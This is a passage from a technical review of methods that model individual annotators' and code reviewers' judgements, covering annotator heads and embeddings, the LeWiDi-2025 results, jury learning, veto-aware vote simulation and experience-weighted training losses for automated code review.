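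The choice between heads and embeddings matters most for people with few labels. *Architectural Sweet Spots for Modeling Human Label Variation* (Heinisch, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2023) used a dataset in which five annotators had judged whether an argument's conclusion followed from its premise. One annotator had 739 training labels and another had 85. The average F1 per annotator was 47.6 for a majority-vote model, 44.0 for separate models, 53.8 for heads and 66.0 for a model with annotator embeddings. The embedding model scored 56.1 for the annotator it predicted worst, against 43.7 for heads.

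The embedding model rarely predicted that two annotators would disagree. In another of the datasets, five annotators rated how concrete public comments about traffic planning were. One comment was a single phrase about a cycle lane blocked by cars. Two annotators rated it highly concrete, two intermediate and one low. The embedding model predicted "intermediate" for all five. A version with a separate text encoder for each person got four of the five right, but few projects would have the resources for one encoder per reviewer.

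Because people agree most of the time, a model can score well on individual labels by predicting the common view, without learning how individuals differ. A fair test for code review would also check whether the model predicts disagreements about as often as they occur and puts the right people on each side. Xu and Jurgens describe a newer approach in which a second network generates a small set of weight adjustments for each annotator, which may avoid having to store a separate model for everyone.

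### Past judgements in the prompt

Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues organised LeWiDi-2025, the largest recent comparison of these methods, as a competition for systems that learn from disagreement (*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 2025). In the first task, systems predicted the distribution of labels for each item, and in the second, the label that each annotator gave. The four datasets covered irony in nine languages, sarcasm in English conversations, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another. Fifteen teams submitted predictions.

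The winners of both tasks, Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, prompted Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter language model, with as many of an annotator's past ratings as fit into 3,000 tokens, followed by the new item. That allowed an average of 16 to 35 ratings, depending on the dataset. They also trained the model on prompts of this form, first with more than 40 other datasets and then with the competition's own. The runners-up, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, gave GPT-4o ten past labels per person and did no training. The third-place team, twinhter, trained a smaller model on pairs of a text and an annotator.

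The table gives the error in predicting individual annotators' responses, where lower is better. For irony and logical relation, the error is the share of wrong labels. The other two datasets use rating scales, so the error is the average distance from the annotator's actual rating, as a share of the whole scale.

| Dataset | Annotators | Training ratings per person | Always the most common label | Sorensen and Choi | Ignatev and colleagues | twinhter |
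|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 120 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.300 | 0.319 |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 29 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.172 | 0.228 |
| Same meaning | 4 | 400 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.134 | 0.080 |
| Logical relation | 4 | 361 | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.228 | 0.124 |

The irony dataset is the most like review verdicts, because it has two possible answers and hundreds of annotators. It also had the smallest gains. The winning system was wrong 28.9 per cent of the time, compared with 31.6 per cent for always giving the most common answer. No other system did significantly better than that. The large improvements came on datasets where four annotators each gave hundreds of ratings, or where annotators used a scale and some could tend to rate higher than others.

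The first task had a similar result. The three leading systems predicted each annotator's label and then combined the predictions into a distribution, which suggests that modelling individuals is a good way to predict the vote shares. For irony, though, a team that used no information about the annotators tied for first place. Its predictions had a distance of 0.428 from the true distribution, compared with 0.422 for Sorensen and Choi and 0.518 for the most common distribution.

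Sorensen and Choi then removed parts of their system to see what mattered. With only one past rating in the prompt, the error rose from 0.156 to 0.185 on sarcasm and from 0.119 to 0.216 on questions with the same meaning. Removing age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. Without training on the competition's data, the system's error on irony rose to 0.316, no better than always giving the most common answer. One of Ignatev and colleagues' untrained versions, which used GPT-4o, had an error of 0.294, so a stronger model may make up for some of the missing training. Both systems are more than a year old, and current models might do better.

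Ignatev and colleagues looked at what GPT-4o and two other models had learned from the examples. One annotator gave a score of 0 to most pairs of questions that were merely unrelated, while others gave negative scores, and the models reproduced this pattern. They were worse at finding disagreement about items that looked simple, often predicting that everyone would agree. In one such item, somebody recalls the days when a silver rupee was a day's salary, and another person replies by asking how old they are. More than half of the annotators called the reply ironic.

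With prompting, a code review model can use a reviewer's latest verdicts immediately, without retraining. On the two small datasets, the leading systems also used annotators' written explanations of their labels, which generally helped. Review comments could serve as such explanations, at least for objections. But diffs are much longer than tweets, so fewer examples would fit in the same prompt.

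### Personal judgements of code

Only one of these methods has had a close test on judgements of code. In *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*, Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how readable a particular person would find a piece of Java. They used two existing datasets. In one, 120 people had rated 100 snippets of about three statements each, and in the other, nine people had rated 200 complete methods. The raters were mostly computer science students. The researchers converted the five-point ratings into "unreadable", "neutral" and "readable".

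Their general model predicts one label for everyone from features of the code's structure, appearance and wording. For each rater, they trained it on the labels that the other raters had most often given. The personalised model was GPT-4o, with three of the rater's own ratings in the prompt. The researchers chose the three snippets at random or because the other raters had disagreed about them. The table gives the average F1 over the three labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. The range covers the results from three ways of choosing the examples.

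| Model | 200 methods, 9 raters | 100 snippets, 120 raters |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o with three of the rater's own ratings | 0.38 | 0.34–0.35 |

The personalised model did slightly worse than the general model on average, and much worse at finding code that a rater would call unreadable. On the short snippets, its F1 for that label was 0.20 to 0.23, compared with 0.46 or 0.47 for the general model.

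This comparison is weaker evidence against personalisation than it appears, because the general model had learned from hundreds of other people's ratings, while GPT-4o was given only three ratings. A fairer test would start with the same general training for both models and add the personal examples to only one. On the complete methods, GPT-4o scored 0.35 with no examples and 0.38 with three, so the examples may have helped a little. Three is also far fewer than the 16 to 35 examples that Sorensen and Choi used.

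A good personalised model also had plenty of room to improve on a general one. On the full sets of snippets, Vitale and colleagues calculated the score of an ideal general model that always gives the label most raters chose. It reached only 0.53 on the methods and 0.39 on the short snippets. Any model that gives every rater the same label can't do much better, however well it analyses the code.

Some of the remaining variation may be impossible to predict. The researchers sampled 384 pairs of snippets from each dataset, with both snippets in a pair rated by the same person, and asked whether any rational preference could explain the two ratings. They accepted unusual preferences, such as a dislike of descriptive names, as long as the snippets differed in a way that fitted the preference. They still found no explanation for 32 per cent of the pairs of short snippets and 23 per cent of the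 pairs of methods. In one such pair, the rater had called one snippet neutral and a very similar one readable.

These are shares of pairs, and a single careless rating can make a pair contradictory. If careless ratings were independent and always led to a contradiction, the results could be explained by about 17 and 13 per cent of ratings being careless. The researchers may also have missed some reasons, since two of them initially disagreed about 15 per cent of the pairs of methods. Even so, a personalised model trained on such data would partly learn moods and slips.

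Professional reviewers may be more consistent and more alike. Vitale and colleagues describe a survey by Sergeyuk and colleagues in which ten Java developers with similar backgrounds rated 30 snippets written by a language model. The developers' agreement was 0.78, where 1 is perfect. But as with style, a reviewer may dislike how a change reads and still approve it.

*MPCODER* (Dai, Yao and colleagues, 2024) also learns a set of vectors for each programmer, but uses them to write code rather than judge it. It places a user's vectors in front of a programming question so that a language model answers in that user's style. Most of the model's weights stay fixed, which avoids training a copy for each user. The data came from a teaching website where most users had solved only a few problems, and the larger of the two datasets has 1,121 users with an average of 31 solutions each. A reviewer's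 own code might help to model them when they have given few verdicts, although people don't always expect others to code the way they do.

### What averaging the heads can test

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compares three models trained on HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three annotators. The first model learned from majority votes (hard labels) and the second from vote shares (soft labels). The third had 106 heads, one for each annotator with at least 50 training posts, and averaged their probabilities to get one answer per post. The paper scores all three models against the majority label, and by that measure the results seem to count against modelling individuals.

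| Measure | Hard labels | Soft labels | 106 heads, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on split posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on split posts with the majority label "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong on hateful-or-offensive splits | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

The averaged heads were the least accurate on split posts, and the researchers conclude that no change to the model will fix the problem and that annotation has to change instead. But accuracy here means agreement with the majority. Suppose two annotators call a post hateful and one calls it offensive, and each head correctly predicts its own annotator's label. The averaged answer can match only one side, so the accuracy score doesn't count the correct prediction from the dissenter's head. The experiment therefore shows how well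 the average recovers the majority view, but not whether the heads preserved minority views. Testing that would require comparing each head with its own annotator's labels, especially on posts where that annotator was outvoted.

The scoring can penalise a model even when every head predicts its annotator correctly. Suppose 60 per cent of all annotators would call a post offensive and 40 per cent would call it hateful. The heads would give "offensive" on average, but three annotators chosen at random would produce a majority for "offensive" only 65 per cent of the time, so the model would be marked wrong on about a third of such posts. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can hide minority predictions, and suggest choosing and weighting the annotators as a next step. The lower confidence of the averaged heads is an advantage, because a wrong answer given with 50 per cent confidence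 is easier to catch than one given with 71 per cent.

HateXplain also offers an unusual way to look for annotation errors, because its annotators highlighted the words that led to their decisions. Muhumuza and colleagues took the posts on which annotators disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive. They measured the overlap between each pair of annotators by dividing the number of words both had highlighted by the number either had. If one annotator had misread the post, the highlights should differ. But among pairs who chose different labels, 58 per cent had an overlap above 0.5, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.59 for pairs with different labels and 0.57 for pairs with the same label, and the difference was not significant.

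This suggests that many annotators saw the same evidence but disagreed about when offensive language becomes hateful. It isn't proof, because two people can highlight the same insult when only one of them understood that it was a quotation. Some overlap is also likely by chance in short posts.

A similar test for code review could compare which lines each reviewer commented on. If two reviewers both discuss the line that lowers the log level and reach opposite verdicts, neither has overlooked it. But reviewers who approve often leave no comments, and then the test can't distinguish a reviewer who considered the line and accepted it from one who never read it.

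### Few verdicts, newcomers and changing standards

Review histories are probably harder to learn from than most of these datasets. The reviewers in Qt averaged about 700 reviews each, but the number may vary widely between reviewers, as it did in the emotion data. A model also learns less from approvals than from objections when nearly every verdict is an approval. If a reviewer objects to 10 per cent of changes, 20 verdicts will contain two objections on average. About one in eight such reviewers will have made no objections in 20 verdicts, and a head trained on that record would learn only to approve.

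A new reviewer has no head, and none of the LeWiDi systems had to predict labels from people missing from the training data. Heinisch and colleagues suggest asking a new user to label a few examples. A project could ask a new reviewer to judge some old changes, preferably ones that divided the team, although Vitale and colleagues' results suggest that three would be too few. When a reviewer leaves, their verdicts can stay in the training data, where they still improve the shared encoder, but predictions about what the current team will think should normally exclude their head.

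A reviewer's standards also change over time. If a team starts to require tests in March, a reviewer who approved untested changes in February may object to them in April, and a head trained on both months will predict something in between. Prompting makes this easier to handle, since the prompt can include only recent verdicts. Training on earlier reviews and testing on later ones would show how much the change matters, whereas a random split lets the model learn from verdicts given after the ones it has to predict. Vitale and colleagues cite industrial research by Saraiva and colleagues, who found that changes in a code base over time had little effect on models that predict the next piece of code, but reviewers' standards may change faster than code does.

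The hardest problem may be that reviewers see different parts of the code. Suppose C is the only person who reviews the network layer and objects to 30 per cent of its changes, while colleagues object to 10 per cent of changes elsewhere. C may be strict, or network changes may contain more faults. Either would produce the same verdicts, so no architecture can separate the two explanations without changes that both C and somebody else have reviewed. The readability datasets don't have this problem, because every person rated every snippet. C's head would also have little basis for predicting C's verdicts on user interface changes, and its output might not show that.

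### A head for a role or team

Many of these problems are smaller if a head represents a group. Eight operations engineers with 20 verdicts each provide 160 verdicts, including about 16 objections if they object to one change in ten. The head can make usable predictions for a newcomer to the group from the first day, and it remains usable when somebody leaves.

Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) provide the nearest evidence in *Beyond Majority Voting*, which covers sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages. They measured how often each pair of annotators agreed on the items both had labelled, using Cohen's kappa or a similar statistic, and grouped the annotators who agreed most. They then trained one head per group on the group's majority label for each item. Group heads did better than heads for individual annotators in 11 of the 15 datasets used to compare them. The gain was largest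 for sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin, where F1 rose from 25 to 63. One of the 11 annotators for that dataset had given 7,982 labels and another only 676.

They scored every model against the majority vote, so these results have the same limitation as the HateXplain comparison. Grouping people by agreement would also be difficult in code review, where many pairs of reviewers have reviewed few of the same changes. Formal roles are easier to use, since project members usually know who belongs to the security team or maintains a module. The researcher should record the role each person held at the time of the review, because people change jobs.

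Modelling a role is more realistic than modelling each person when the role's members review similar changes and object for similar reasons, and when few of them have long histories. It works badly when members of the same role judge changes differently. If half of the operations engineers want verbose logs and half want quiet ones, their shared head will predict an average and hide the disagreement. A project can test this by checking whether the role heads predict later verdicts better than a single output for the whole project. A head for one person makes sense for a long-serving maintainer who has given hundreds of verdicts, including many objections, in the areas where the project needs predictions.

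The two can also be combined. Each reviewer's weights can be the role's weights plus a personal adjustment:

score_j(x) = (w_role + d_j) · h(x)

The loss then includes a penalty on the size of d_j, similar to the one Mokhberian and colleagues put on their vectors. A new reviewer starts with d_j at zero and gets the role's prediction. As the reviewer gives more verdicts, d_j can grow, but only if this reduces the prediction error by more than it increases the penalty. The operations engineer who objects to every hidden log message would gradually get a personal prediction about logs but keep the team's prediction for everything else.

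## Jury learning and the choice of whose judgement counts

A project that uses a model to predict each reviewer's verdict must still decide whose predictions to use. Averaging all the predictions gives an equal say to people who have never worked on the code in question. In *jury learning*, someone specifies a panel, such as two security reviewers and one module owner, and the model predicts how that panel would judge the change. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Patel and colleagues developed the method to moderate online comments.

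Nobody appears to have trained such a jury on code review verdicts. The nearest recent work, *From Generic to Personalized* (2026), adapts review comments to the problem-solving style of the developer who reads them. "Jury" can also mean a panel of AI models that grades text without predicting anyone's vote. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), for example, a system picks three AI judges from ten for each text.

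### From ratings to a verdict

Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 social media comments, each of which five people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Each of the 17,280 raters had judged at least 20 comments, given their gender, race, age, education and politics, and answered questions about parenthood and religion. If a rating of 1 or more counts as "toxic", two raters of the same comment disagreed 35.9 per cent of the time.

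The model converts a comment into a vector with BERTweet, a language model trained on tweets. It represents the rater with an annotator embedding and with embeddings for the rater's groups, which help when the rater has given few ratings. A network originally designed for recommender systems combines these vectors, so the model can represent a rater who is strict about only some subjects.

The person in charge of the classifier then fills the seats of a jury, usually 12. A seat can name an individual or describe one, for instance as a Black woman. For each new comment, the system randomly draws people who fit the seats, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats the draw 100 times and takes the median of the averages:

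verdict(x) = median over t of [ (1/12) Σ_{j ∈ J_t} r_j(x) ]

J_t is the t-th jury and r_j(x) is juror j's predicted rating of comment x. With yes-or-no labels, each jury takes a majority vote instead. Because of the median, a few badly predicted jurors rarely change the outcome, although an error that affects most jurors still can. The system also reports how many juries reached the opposite verdict.

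The seats can depend on the comment. For example, six can be fixed and six can vary by topic. The system can also search for a *counterfactual jury*, the one that reverses the verdict with the smallest change to the seats.

### The first experiments

On comments held out from training, the model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average. A standard classifier, which predicts the same rating for everyone, was off by 0.90. A version of the jury model that was given each rater's groups but not their identity was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from including the rater's identity. The average error fell more for Black raters than for most others, from 1.12 to 0.65. Gordon and colleagues also took 550 comments with ten ratings each and treated each comment's raters as a jury. The model's error in predicting these juries' average ratings was 0.27, against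 0.41 for the standard classifier.

They then asked 18 moderators from Discord, Reddit and similar platforms to design juries for an imaginary social network, and analysed 16 of the designs. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that among the dataset's raters, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. On average, the juries' decisions differed from the standard classifier's for 13.6 per cent of comments. Raters were more divided on these comments, with pairs disagreeing 46.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.2 per cent for the rest.

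The moderators' choices can't account for all of the 13.6 per cent, because the comparison changed the model as well as the jury. The two models would have disagreed about some comments even with the same jury. The changed decisions also aren't necessarily better.

### Later tests of the method

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) compares jury learning with five other approaches on five datasets of language judgements. Jury learning often ranked among the second-best methods, but it did much worse on toxicity, where the comments came from the same collection that Gordon and colleagues had used. The new test used a different language model, and only 40 per cent of annotators appeared in both the training and test data. Jury learning may have done badly because it had to predict the judgements of so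 many annotators it had not seen in training.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested how much group membership adds when a model can already identify the annotator, a comparison missing from the original paper. They trained Llama 3, an open language model, to predict individual ratings of texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. Giving it the annotator's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions somewhat. An identification number helped much more, and adding the demographic details to the number made little difference. For new annotators, neither kind of information helped. The demographic details had mainly helped with annotators whose combination of attributes was unique and therefore identified them.

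Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They combined seven or eight attributes per person and trained the model to move the vectors of people who agreed closer together. Its F1 for individual labels was 0.725 on hate speech and 0.645 on toxicity, compared with 0.608 and 0.543 for a model with one head per annotator. But most of the people in the test data were also in the training data, and the comparison didn't include a model with a vector for each person. Eight attributes may nearly identify a person, so this result could have the same explanation as Orlikowski and colleagues'.

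For a software project, these results support choosing jurors from among reviewers whose verdicts the model was trained on. They give little reason to expect the model to predict a new security engineer's verdicts from the job title alone. Roles might predict verdicts better than demographics do, since a role affects what a reviewer looks for in code, but that needs testing on review data.

### One seat can reverse the verdict

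Suppose a change keeps a website's users logged in for 30 days instead of one. Everyone agrees the code works. The security reviewers worry about stolen laptops, while the module's owners want fewer complaints about repeated logins. The model predicts each reviewer's chance of objecting, and the project treats an average above 0.5 as an objection.

| Jury | Predicted chances of objecting | Average | Verdict |
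|---|---|---|---|
| Two security reviewers, one owner | 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.60 | Object |
| One security reviewer, two owners | 0.8, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.43 | Approve |

Different draws of jurors would not change either verdict. If these three security reviewers and two owners are the only candidates, they can form six juries of the first kind, with averages from 0.57 to 0.67, and three of the second kind, with averages from 0.40 to 0.47. The system would report that every jury agreed, whichever composition the project had chosen. That agreement only means that the choice of individuals doesn't matter once the project has fixed the composition.

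The counterfactual search would show how much the verdict depends on the jury's composition, since changing who holds one seat reverses it. The reviewers are weighing convenience against risk, and the project has to decide how much each group's view should count.

### What should define a seat

When the moderators explained why they had given some groups more seats, seven of the 16 mentioned knowledge of the subject and six mentioned marginalisation or past harm. Knowledge is an equally good reason in code review. The nearest equivalent to marginalisation or past harm is probably exposure to a change's consequences, as with engineers who have to repair failures at night.

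Giving module owners more say makes sense for questions of internal design, where several solutions would work and the owner must maintain the chosen one. But owners may give too little weight to the problems their choices cause for others. Security expertise matters for login code but adds little to a decision about a button's colour. A project could make jury seats depend on the change, for instance by adding two security reviewers whenever somebody edits the login module.

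Maintainer status mainly shows who has authority. A jury of maintainers makes sense for predicting whether a change will merge, but less sense for deciding whether it should, because maintainers may not be the people who know the most about the change or have to deal with its effects.

Downstream users are the hardest group to include in the jury. A change to a public interface may force them to rewrite their own programs, yet many of them never review the project's code, so the model has none of their judgements to learn from. The project could ask some of them to judge old changes, but Fleisig and colleagues warn that such requests can burden an under-represented group without giving it much in return.

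Past reviews of similar code might define a jury seat better than any job title. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) reports that five of a person's most similar past Reddit comments predicted their verdicts better than demographics or other self-descriptions. Using many or all of a person's posts gave worse results. A seat on the login jury could therefore go to someone who has reviewed several login changes, whatever their team. The Reddit verdicts concerned social norms, so this too needs testing on code.

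### Approval rules and vetoes

Projects already have rules for combining verdicts, and these rarely involve averaging. The basic rule in Gerrit's design document *Solution* is a logical condition that requires a change to have a +2 and no -2. Gerrit also lets projects require approval from more than one person, or from somebody other than the uploader.

The table applies OpenStack's usual rule, two +2 scores and no -2, to three sets of scores.

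| Scores | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 2.0 | Needs another +2 |
| +2, +2, +2, +2, -2 | 1.2 | Blocked |
| +2, +2, -1 | 1.0 | Can merge |

The only change that can merge has the lowest average. Any threshold low enough to admit it would also admit the other two, so no threshold on the average can reproduce the rule.

Making a -2 count for far more, say -1,000 points, would fix this for recorded votes but not for predictions. A 1 per cent chance of a -2 would then subtract 10 points, enough to cancel five certain +2 scores, and the model would block almost everything.

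The median also works poorly when a single reviewer can veto a change. If one of 20 core reviewers would block a change, a random jury of three would include that person only 15 per cent of the time, so the median jury would not contain the objector. Gordon and colleagues chose the median to stop a few unusual jurors from deciding the outcome, but a veto lets one person do so.

A better method is to simulate the votes. The model predicts each reviewer's chance of giving every possible score. The system then draws one score per reviewer, applies the project's merge rule, and repeats this many times. The result is the share of simulations in which the change could merge. If five core reviewers each have a 5 per cent chance of blocking the change with a -2, the average chance is 5 per cent, but the chance that at least one of them blocks it is 23 per cent. This assumes they vote independently,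 which reviewers often don't. The simulation should include everyone who is likely to review the change and has the power to block it, not a random sample.

The number of seats each group has also matters less under a veto. If any objection could block the longer login sessions, the first jury would block them 98 per cent of the time and the second 89 per cent. The main decision would be who gets a veto. Vetoes can block correct code as well as faulty code. *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (Rajan, 2025) describes an automated code checker that computes a weighted score from four programs. One serious security finding fails the code whatever the score, while style findings can never fail it. On 99 code samples, the checker caught 76 per cent of the faulty ones but also flagged half of the correct ones. Taking away the style program's power to fail code had cut false alarms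 by 40 percentage points.

A researcher also has to find out which rule a project actually follows. According to OpenStack's *Core Reviewer’s Guide*, the software enforces only one +2, and each project decides whether to require a second. OpenStack encourages projects to require both, but some ask for only one and many relax the rule for trivial changes. A simulation based only on the software's settings would let too many changes through.

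Even a veto is usually open to discussion, and many changes merge after the reviewer withdraws a -2. On the mailing list of coreboot, an open-source firmware project, one developer proposed rules under which a -2 would work as a veto only while somebody was prepared to defend it. Others could remove a -2 if the reviewer hadn't explained it within 24 hours. If the reviewer then didn't respond to a reply within four weeks, the change could merge with at least twice as many +2 scores as -2 scores.

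Predicted jurors can't defend their objections, and the jury's average doesn't include reasons. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) shows how much reasons can matter, although it used AI agents as reviewers. One agent reviewed 100 real pull requests and another criticised its reviews. At first the critic sometimes dropped a valid concern when the reviewer replied confidently without citing code. The pair's F1 for matching human reviewers' comments was 0.457, below a single agent's 0.495. It rose to 0.533 when the critic had to state whether it had evidence from the code for each concern, and the reviewer had to cite code to settle any concern without such evidence.

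### Objections to predicted reviewers

Reviewers who give a verdict on one change haven't agreed to let a model vote for them on the next. Their past reviews may be public, but a forecast of how they would judge new work is more personal. A vote can also carry responsibility. In the open-source project TYPO3, reviewers who give a -2 take responsibility for the patch, according to *Review a patch as a Core Merger*. A predicted reviewer can't take responsibility, and Gordon and colleagues warn that organisations could use a jury to avoid blame for their own decisions. A project can avoid much of this problem by using predictions only to decide whom to ask, and letting that person cast the vote. Some reviewers may still dislike being profiled, so they should be able to see the predictions about them and opt out.

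Jury learning is difficult to apply to small teams. Gordon and colleagues could draw jurors from thousands of raters, and their interface does not allow a group with too few members on a jury. A software project may have only three security reviewers, and drawing 100 juries from those three adds no information about what a fourth would think. It would be more honest to name the three reviewers than to present them as a sample of security opinion.

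The people a jury most needs to represent may also be the hardest to predict. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate 32 trained annotators who had compared pairs of AI responses. Giving a model up to eight of an annotator's past judgements, some with the annotator's spoken explanations, raised accuracy by as much as 9.9 percentage points over a model given no information about the person. But annotators who often departed from the consensus were harder to simulate. If the same is true of code reviewers, a model simulating a habitual dissenter on a jury may produce something close to the common view.

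Somebody could also choose a jury to get the answer they want, and the counterfactual search would show them which seats to change. Gordon and colleagues accept that a jury of racist members would produce a racist classifier. They reply that ordinary training also has a jury, which nobody chose. In the toxicity data that jury was 74 per cent White, and in code review it would consist largely of whoever reviews most. They recommend publishing a jury's composition so that the people affected can challenge it. A software project could also keep the composition in a file in its repository, so that changing it would require a review. The project should also settle the composition before seeing the predictions for a disputed change.

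The objection most specific to code review is that expertise differs from social identity. Thirteen of the 16 moderators aimed for diversity, equal representation or fairness, which makes sense when people differ over what they find insulting. But a security reviewer may object to a change because they know of an attack that the module's owner doesn't. Averaging their predicted judgements would then treat the owner's ignorance as a competing point of view. One response is to give experienced reviewers more weight during training, though this doesn't settle who should decide questions of preference.

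A project can test whether role-based seats are useful. It could train one model on reviewers' identities, one on their roles and one on both, then compare how well each predicts later verdicts, including those of reviewers who joined after the training data ended. If adding roles to identities didn't improve the predictions, and roles didn't help predict newcomers' verdicts, a "security seat" would represent only the people who had filled it.

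## Loss functions that weight reviewers and contested examples

A project can also give some reviewers' judgement more weight when it trains a model, by penalising errors on their comments more heavily. Lin and colleagues did this with the CodeReviewer data, weighting each comment by its writer's experience in the project. Their loss function is the most direct precedent in code review for training on differences between reviewers. Other loss functions, tested mainly on language tasks, either give less weight to examples that annotators disagreed on or train the model to predict the annotators' votes as a second task. Disagreement is also a problem for reward models, which score a model's outputs for further training and can hide the disagreement completely.

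### Weighting comments by the writer's experience

Lin and colleagues measured experience in two ways. *Authoring ownership* (ACO) is the reviewer's share of the commits, or saved edits, made before the comment. *Reviewing ownership* (RSO) is the share of earlier closed pull requests that the reviewer commented on:

ACO = commits by the reviewer / all commits

RSO = closed pull requests the reviewer commented on / all closed pull requests

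They calculated both for the whole repository, for the top-level directory, and for the folder containing the file under review.

The usual loss for a generated comment adds up the cross-entropy for each successive token, which is roughly a word. The experience-aware loss multiplies that sum by a weight, ω:

L = −ω Σ log P(w_t | c, w_1, …, w_{t−1})

Here c is the code change and w_t is the t-th token of the human comment. The researchers tried four formulas for ω. The table shows the formulas applied at folder level to two comments from the dataset. One is the warning that a line would crash on a null value. Its writer had made 33 per cent of the earlier commits to the folder and reviewed 37 per cent of its pull requests. The other is the remark by a reviewer who was confused about two variable names and had done neither.

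| Experience counted | Weight | Crash warning | Confused remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoring | e^(1 + ACO) | 3.78 | 2.72 |
| Reviewing | e^(1 + RSO) | 3.94 | 2.72 |
| Average of the two | e^(1 + (ACO + RSO)/2) | 3.86 | 2.72 |
| Larger of the two | e^(1 + max(ACO, RSO)) | 3.94 | 2.72 |

Under the first formula, a reviewer with no authoring share gets a weight of e, or 2.72, one who wrote half of the commits gets 4.48, and one who wrote all of them gets 7.39. No reviewer can therefore count more than e times as much as another, and most differences are far smaller. The average authoring share at folder level was 12 per cent in the training data, and a comment from a reviewer with that share counts only 13 per cent more than a newcomer's. The weight also depends on whether authorship is measured by folder or across the whole repository. The reviewer who wrote the crash warning had made only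 1 per cent of the repository's commits, so a repository-level weight would treat this reviewer almost like a newcomer.

Shares also depend on project size. The leading maintainer of a very large project might have written 5 per cent of its commits and get a weight of 2.86, while someone who wrote half the commits in a small project would get 4.48. In Lin and colleagues' data, the average repository-level reviewing share was 21 per cent in the training projects and 31 per cent in the smaller projects used for testing. Ranking reviewers within each project would avoid this problem.

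### Results out of 100 comments

Lin and colleagues trained 16 models on comments from 519 of their 826 repositories, keeping the rest for validation and testing. Twelve models used the new loss, one for each combination of four formulas and three levels. Three used an earlier method, and one was CodeReviewer with an unweighted loss. The researchers then judged 100 comments from each model without knowing which model had written them. They counted a comment as applicable if it made a relevant point about the change, even if the human reviewer had said something else. Functional issues are faults that can make the program fail when it runs.

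| Comments out of 100 | No weights | Average of 12 weighted models | Best weighted model | Gain of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning as the human comment | 20 | 20.8 | 23 | 15% |
| Applicable | 42 | 47.8 | 54 | 29% |
| Suggests a solution | 27 | 31.6 | 42 | 56% |
| Gives a reason | 8 | 12.5 | 18 | 125% |
| Raises a functional issue | 7 | 11.0 | 16 | 129% |

The 129 per cent gain is nine more comments. No single model achieved all the best results. The model that raised 16 functional issues generated 46 applicable comments, only four more than CodeReviewer.

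The averages are a better guide than the best results, and they suggest a modest improvement. All 12 weighted models raised more functional issues than CodeReviewer, and 11 made more applicable comments. But only the best model's gain on each measure was statistically significant. If the weights had no effect and the 12 tests were independent, there would still be a 46 per cent chance of at least one significant result. All 12 models were also compared with the same unweighted model, which was trained only once, so they would all look better if that training run happened to go badly. A useful check would be to train a model with the same weights assigned to comments at random. If it did equally well, experience would not explain the improvement.

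*Improving Automated Code Reviews* (Lin, Treude and Thongtanunam, 2024) used an earlier method, *oversampling*, which repeats chosen examples in the training data. It called a reviewer "major" if their share of commits or reviews was at least 5 per cent, and repeated major reviewers' comments about four times. This weighting is cruder than the newer loss because it counts a reviewer with a 5.1 per cent share about four times as much as one with 4.9 per cent, while the newer loss would count them almost equally. The later paper retrained the oversampling models with recalculated shares and evaluated them again, which gives a rare chance to see whether such gains hold up.

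| Comments out of 100 | No weights | Major authors | Major reviewers | Major in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicable, first study | 40 | 45 | 43 | 43 |
| Applicable, later study | 42 | 44 | 38 | 40 |
| Gives a reason, first study | 4 | 9 | 16 | 15 |
| Gives a reason, later study | 8 | 20 | 16 | 16 |

The gain in applicable comments disappeared for two of the three models, while the gain in comments with reasons remained. In the first study, two raters also agreed poorly on applicability, with kappas between 0.12 and 0.35 on the same 25 comments from each model. Raters in the later study reached 0.86 after refining their guidelines. Learning from experienced reviewers therefore seems to make a model give reasons for its comments more often, but the evidence that its comments are more often relevant is weaker.

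### Experience as a stand-in for quality

Experienced reviewers write different comments on average. Lin and colleagues compared 88 comments by reviewers with no recorded experience in the project with 88 by reviewers who had very large shares of its commits and reviews. The experienced reviewers gave reasons more often (by 34 percentage points) and raised more functional defects and logical errors. The newcomers wrote more about naming and layout, and most of the functional issues they raised were obvious syntax errors.

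The weights apply this average to every comment, right or wrong. They assume that differences between reviewers come mainly from skill, and that a reviewer's share of past work measures that skill. A security specialist who joins a project to review its login code therefore starts with the lowest possible weight. Unlike a Dawid-Skene model, the experience-aware loss does not estimate how often each reviewer is right.

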